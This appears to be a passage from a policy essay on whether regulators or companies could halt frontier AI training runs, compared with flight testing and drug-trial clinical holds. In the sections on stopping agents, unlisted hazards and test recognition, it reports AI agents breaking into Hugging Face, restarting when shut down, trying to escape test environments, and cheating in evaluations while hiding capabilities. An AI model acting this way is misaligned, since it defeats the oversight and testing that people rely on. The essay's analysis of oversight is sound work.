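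The managers responsible for a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This would give them a personal reason to be careful, but it might also give them a reason to call an incident minor, so someone else should classify incidents.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November it listed them among the processes it had introduced. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't have applied to the pretraining that Anthropic postponed.

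### What outsiders could stop

Most proposals for outside oversight would let someone inspect a training run but not halt it. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could notice a problem much earlier than the FDA usually hears about one in a drug trial, but they can only advise and report unless their agreement with the company includes a veto.

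The White House accord of 29 September goes no further. President Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so an auditor or committee can stop a run only if the company gives it that power. A board committee can at least go to the full board, which employs the chief executive, while an auditor depends on the company for its fee, as a phase I unit depends on its sponsor.

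State law offers little more control over training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state halt a training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet that law, applies its risk processes to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so they may not cover a model still in training. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to register with the state but not to get permission to train.

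Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to set up their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could stop a developer only if the companies gave it the power to do so.

OpenAI has also proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, left open how this would be enforced and what role governments would play. They argue that common standards would keep a careful company from falling behind. OpenAI says its own pause hurt its competitive position, and it didn't know whether other developers were applying comparable standards.

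The proposed measure of capability is also a problem. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code, so a developer could pass a threshold without anyone else being able to tell.

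Amodei's November proposals would give outside bodies the most power. As Mathur describes them, a developer would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block internal training as well as commercial release if they found the risk unacceptable. This power to block would be close to a clinical hold, but it would need legislation.

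## Where AI training differs from flight tests and drug trials

Amodei's proposal to let regulators block internal training is a form of approval regulation. Under such a system, a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has seen test results and agreed. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, adapts the FAA's process for certifying aircraft. He notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In his scheme, a developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing would go through four stages:

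1. Before training, it applies for authorisation, giving a timeline, its security measures and estimates of how the model's capabilities will grow.
2. During training, the regulator monitors the run and lists what the model must satisfy before release, and the developer plans experiments to show that it does.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
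4. If the regulator is satisfied, it sets the conditions for release.

Salvador thinks this would suit AI because developers build models in a fairly standard sequence and few can afford to build the largest ones. But aviation is a precedent only for the later stages, since the FAA has no formal authority over development flights. Drug regulation is a better precedent for a gate before training, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses it as one.

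Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They think approval fits poorly where regulators can't easily define the product, where nobody can estimate how likely the harms are, and where many parties share the work. They don't rule out approval and expect better testing methods to help.

Most of the differences between training a model and testing an aircraft or a drug require only a different design, and two are reasons to want a stronger authority. One difference, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, could invalidate the comparison.

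### Where one step ends

Test teams rely on a gap between steps to review the results, after the aircraft has slowed down or the cohort has finished its doses. A training run can continue for months without a gap. But speed and dose are also continuous, and test teams chose how to divide them into steps. A developer can do the same by saving a copy of the model after a planned amount of training, testing it, and waiting for a decision.

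The start of a large run is another obvious gate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that governments start by requiring a risk assessment before each such run and later require approval, as they do for rocket launches. Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out these runs, once or twice a year. Gates at those points alone would have missed much of what OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026, which was reinforcement learning. A workable scheme would also need gates for reinforcement learning and before employees start using a new model.

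It is harder to find an equivalent of the dose. Several governments have used the amount of computing, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the computing used in pretraining as an example of how such a proxy can go wrong. Salvador reports that training runs have grown more than fourfold a year and that algorithms have improved at a similar pace. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a quarter each year, and a law covers models that use at least 10²⁶ operations:

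- needed for that capability when the law passes: 10²⁶ operations
- one year later: 2.5 × 10²⁵
- two years later: about 6 × 10²⁴

After two years, models as capable as those the law was written to cover would fall below its threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold regularly or base the steps on measured capabilities. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem, which is why dose committees look at the level of the drug in the blood as well as the dose.

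### What a stop leaves behind

After a "knock it off" call, a pilot returns to conditions that earlier flights have shown to be safe. Stopping a training run allows an even more complete return in one way, because the developer can go back to an earlier copy of the model. But the latest copy still exists, and customers are still using older models. Salvador explains that a trained model is in effect a single computer file, and that a thief who copies it gets nearly everything the developer paid for. He cites a finding by RAND, a policy institute, that even heavy spending on security might not keep out a hostile state.

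A model already working as an agent is harder to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places to intervene, from the model itself to the power supply, and none of them stops everything. If the company blocks the model's output, other systems may still carry out instructions the model has already sent. If somebody shuts down the server running the agent's program, the program may restart elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need.

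Perez also analysed 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the missing element was usually legal authority, but for autonomous systems it was the technical means in 30 of 35 cases. A phase I clinic always has the means, since staff can withhold the drug. The 30 cases are weak evidence about training, however, because half involved vehicles and only six involved software agents. Perez also warns that his classification of autonomy is among the least reliable parts of the data.

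Chemical plants face a similar difficulty. An abrupt shutdown can cause the leak that operators want to prevent, so trained staff shut the plant down in a set order. An AI developer could define a safe state for its agents in advance, with their passwords withdrawn, their pending tasks cancelled, the model file locked away and the logs kept. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require part of this. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model and its records, and might have to move users to an earlier version. Moving users helps only if the earlier version is safe.

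A stopped training run leaves behind a partly trained model that the developer must guard, so the decision to start a run deserves more scrutiny than the decision to start a test point in flight.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A test hazard analysis covers only what its writers thought of, and Gulfstream's left out the stall that caused the crash. AI developers have less experience to draw on. Perez acknowledges that his list of six places to intervene left out one that the Hugging Face break-in revealed. The agents had communicated through a shared store of software components, which they should have been able to read but not change.

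Drug trials partly avoid this problem by basing stop criteria on outcomes. The European Medicines Agency's rule applies to any serious reaction, predicted or not. The AI Kill Switch Act would similarly let the government step in if unintended AI conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down or hid its actions from monitors.

Criteria based on outcomes work well only if the first bad outcome is small. In a phase I trial, one person falls ill and staff can protect the others, but a threshold of ten deaths would be reached very late. It would be better to stop training when a model tries to leave the test environment, even if it fails. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would therefore miss many such attempts, just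 as a drug regulator that ignored reactions during trials would learn about most of them too late. The Hugging Face break-in began during structured testing.

### Reviewers outside the company

The FDA has long employed specialists who can read a toxicology report without the sponsor's help. Public bodies have far fewer people who can judge a training run. The European Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office. A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

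These numbers are small, but so is the number of developers. Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. If ten companies each carried out two large runs a year, the Commission's unit would have nearly two people per run:

36 ÷ (10 × 2) = 1.8

That is a small staff, especially as the unit has other work, but a government can hire more people. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code.

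A shortage of reliable tests is more serious than a shortage of people. Salvador's most urgent recommendations include better evaluation methods, because without them a regulator can only check whether the developer kept its promises.

### When a model recognises the test

Flight tests and drug trials both rely on each step giving trustworthy information about the next. An AI model, unlike an aircraft wing, may recognise that it is being tested and then behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Perez notes that Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated in emissions tests, but only because people had programmed them to. He also cites a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably admitted it.

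A clean record is then worth much less than it seems. In the earlier example, 100 clean tests put the true rate of attacks below about 3 percent. But suppose the model recognised 90 of them and behaved well for that reason. Only the other ten are informative, and they are compatible with a much higher rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26 percent

If the model recognised all 100, the developer would have learned nothing about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

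Human volunteers hide symptoms too, and doctors respond by relying more on blood tests. Developers can likewise look for evidence that is harder for the model to control, such as its internal workings or its behavior on ordinary tasks. Salvador also suggests estimating a model's capabilities before each training checkpoint and comparing the estimate with the result, much as engineers do with flutter. A large gap in either direction would be a reason to stop. The comparison might reveal a sudden jump in ability, but not an ability the model had concealed all along.

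If developers can't find such evidence, the comparison with gradual build-up fails, because each clean result would encourage them to start a larger run whose danger nobody had measured. A developer could still proceed with barriers and monitors designed for a model that misbehaves, but the decision would then depend on how good those safeguards were and very little on the model's record.

### People who never agreed

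Test pilots know the risks of their work, and drug trial volunteers consent and can withdraw. But nobody at Hugging Face agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Salvador argues that the largest risks from AI fall on whole populations while developers and users get most of the benefits, and that this imbalance probably needs direct government regulation.

Consent also protects volunteers in drug trials. A volunteer who sees another leave for hospital can refuse the next dose, but members of the public can't withdraw from a training run, and few would know about it. Somebody has to be able to refuse for them, which is a reason to give a public authority more power over training than the FDA has over dose increases. The range safety officer at Edwards Air Force Base already has a limited form of this power on the public's behalf. Rocket launches, one of Belfield's examples, are also a closer parallel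 to AI training than phase I trials are, because strangers bear part of the risk.

A delay may also harm strangers if the postponed model would have helped researchers find a treatment. And some people dispute the danger. President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If he is right, an approval process would cause delays and protect very few people. But at present each developer acts on its own view of the risk and so decides for everybody else, which is hard to defend whichever view is correct.

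### What a rival gains

A clinical hold protects the volunteers in that trial whatever other drug companies do. A pause in AI training protects the public much less if a rival carries on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each plan a run with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster:

- both go ahead: 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2 percent
- one pauses: 1 percent
- one pauses, and the other hurries to take the lead and doubles its own risk: 2 percent

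In the third case, the careful company has fallen behind its competitors and the public is no safer. This is the best argument against expecting companies to pause alone, and it also supports having an authority that can stop all of them.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested a way around the problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies other developers, who also pause related work. They resume only once they have suitable precautions and meet agreed safety thresholds. The arrangement could be voluntary, contractual, run by a shared auditor or required by law.

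Alaga and Schuett warn that an agreement between competitors to stop work could break antitrust law. It might also discourage developers from looking hard for dangers, since a failed test would halt their own work, and other developers would have strong reason to dispute the result. A legal requirement would largely solve the antitrust problem, but a national law can't bind a rival abroad.

Interest in coordination has grown since then. Perez reports that 1,293 employees of AI companies called in July 2026 for an international capacity to pace AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes building the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI worldwide before deciding whether to use them. It concedes that a halt could last decades, a much bigger commitment than a hold on a drug trial.

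Belfield would enforce the rules through the supply of advanced chips, which few companies make. A developer that refused oversight couldn't accumulate enough of them for a large training run. He acknowledges that the plan becomes much less attractive if better algorithms reduce the need for computing power, or if developers learn to spread training across many sites.

### Who can order a halt

Seven of the 40 AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed contain a binding requirement to stop something. These requirements apply to systems in operation, services or sales, and none expressly lets a public body halt a training run.

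The European Commission has the broadest powers over the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate their developers, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

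The article doesn't mention training, but it lets the Commission request "mitigation measures" if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. A lawyer might argue that these include pausing further training, but the wording makes that far from certain. A recall does little about an unreleased model, though a company that hopes to sell in Europe has good reason to listen to the Commission.

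The Commission has started with requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first to 29 August, and some concerned safety and security. Asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

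In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 explicitly does not authorise mandatory approval of new models. A week later, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter against a known way round the safeguards. A government can evidently stop the use of a model quickly, but Perez found no dedicated law behind this action, which restricted access to the models rather than their training.

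Several bills would go further:

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Effect on a model still in training |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Before Congress | None until the developer offers the system to others |
| Sanders and Casar bills | Before Congress | Pause above 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists |
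| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developer would have needed the ability to shut the run down |

The Sanders and Casar threshold, described in Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, is low. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took twice that amount. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

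Mark and Scher think that American courts would probably let the government require approval before training if Congress passed a law for it. They worry more that an agency's normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress could reduce that problem by writing into the law that a large training run may not start without approval, and leaving the agency to update the tests.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act when a company's conduct presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. But the FDA can hold a phase I trial merely because information is missing. Because an AI model may hide what it can do, missing information could be the government's only warning of a danger.
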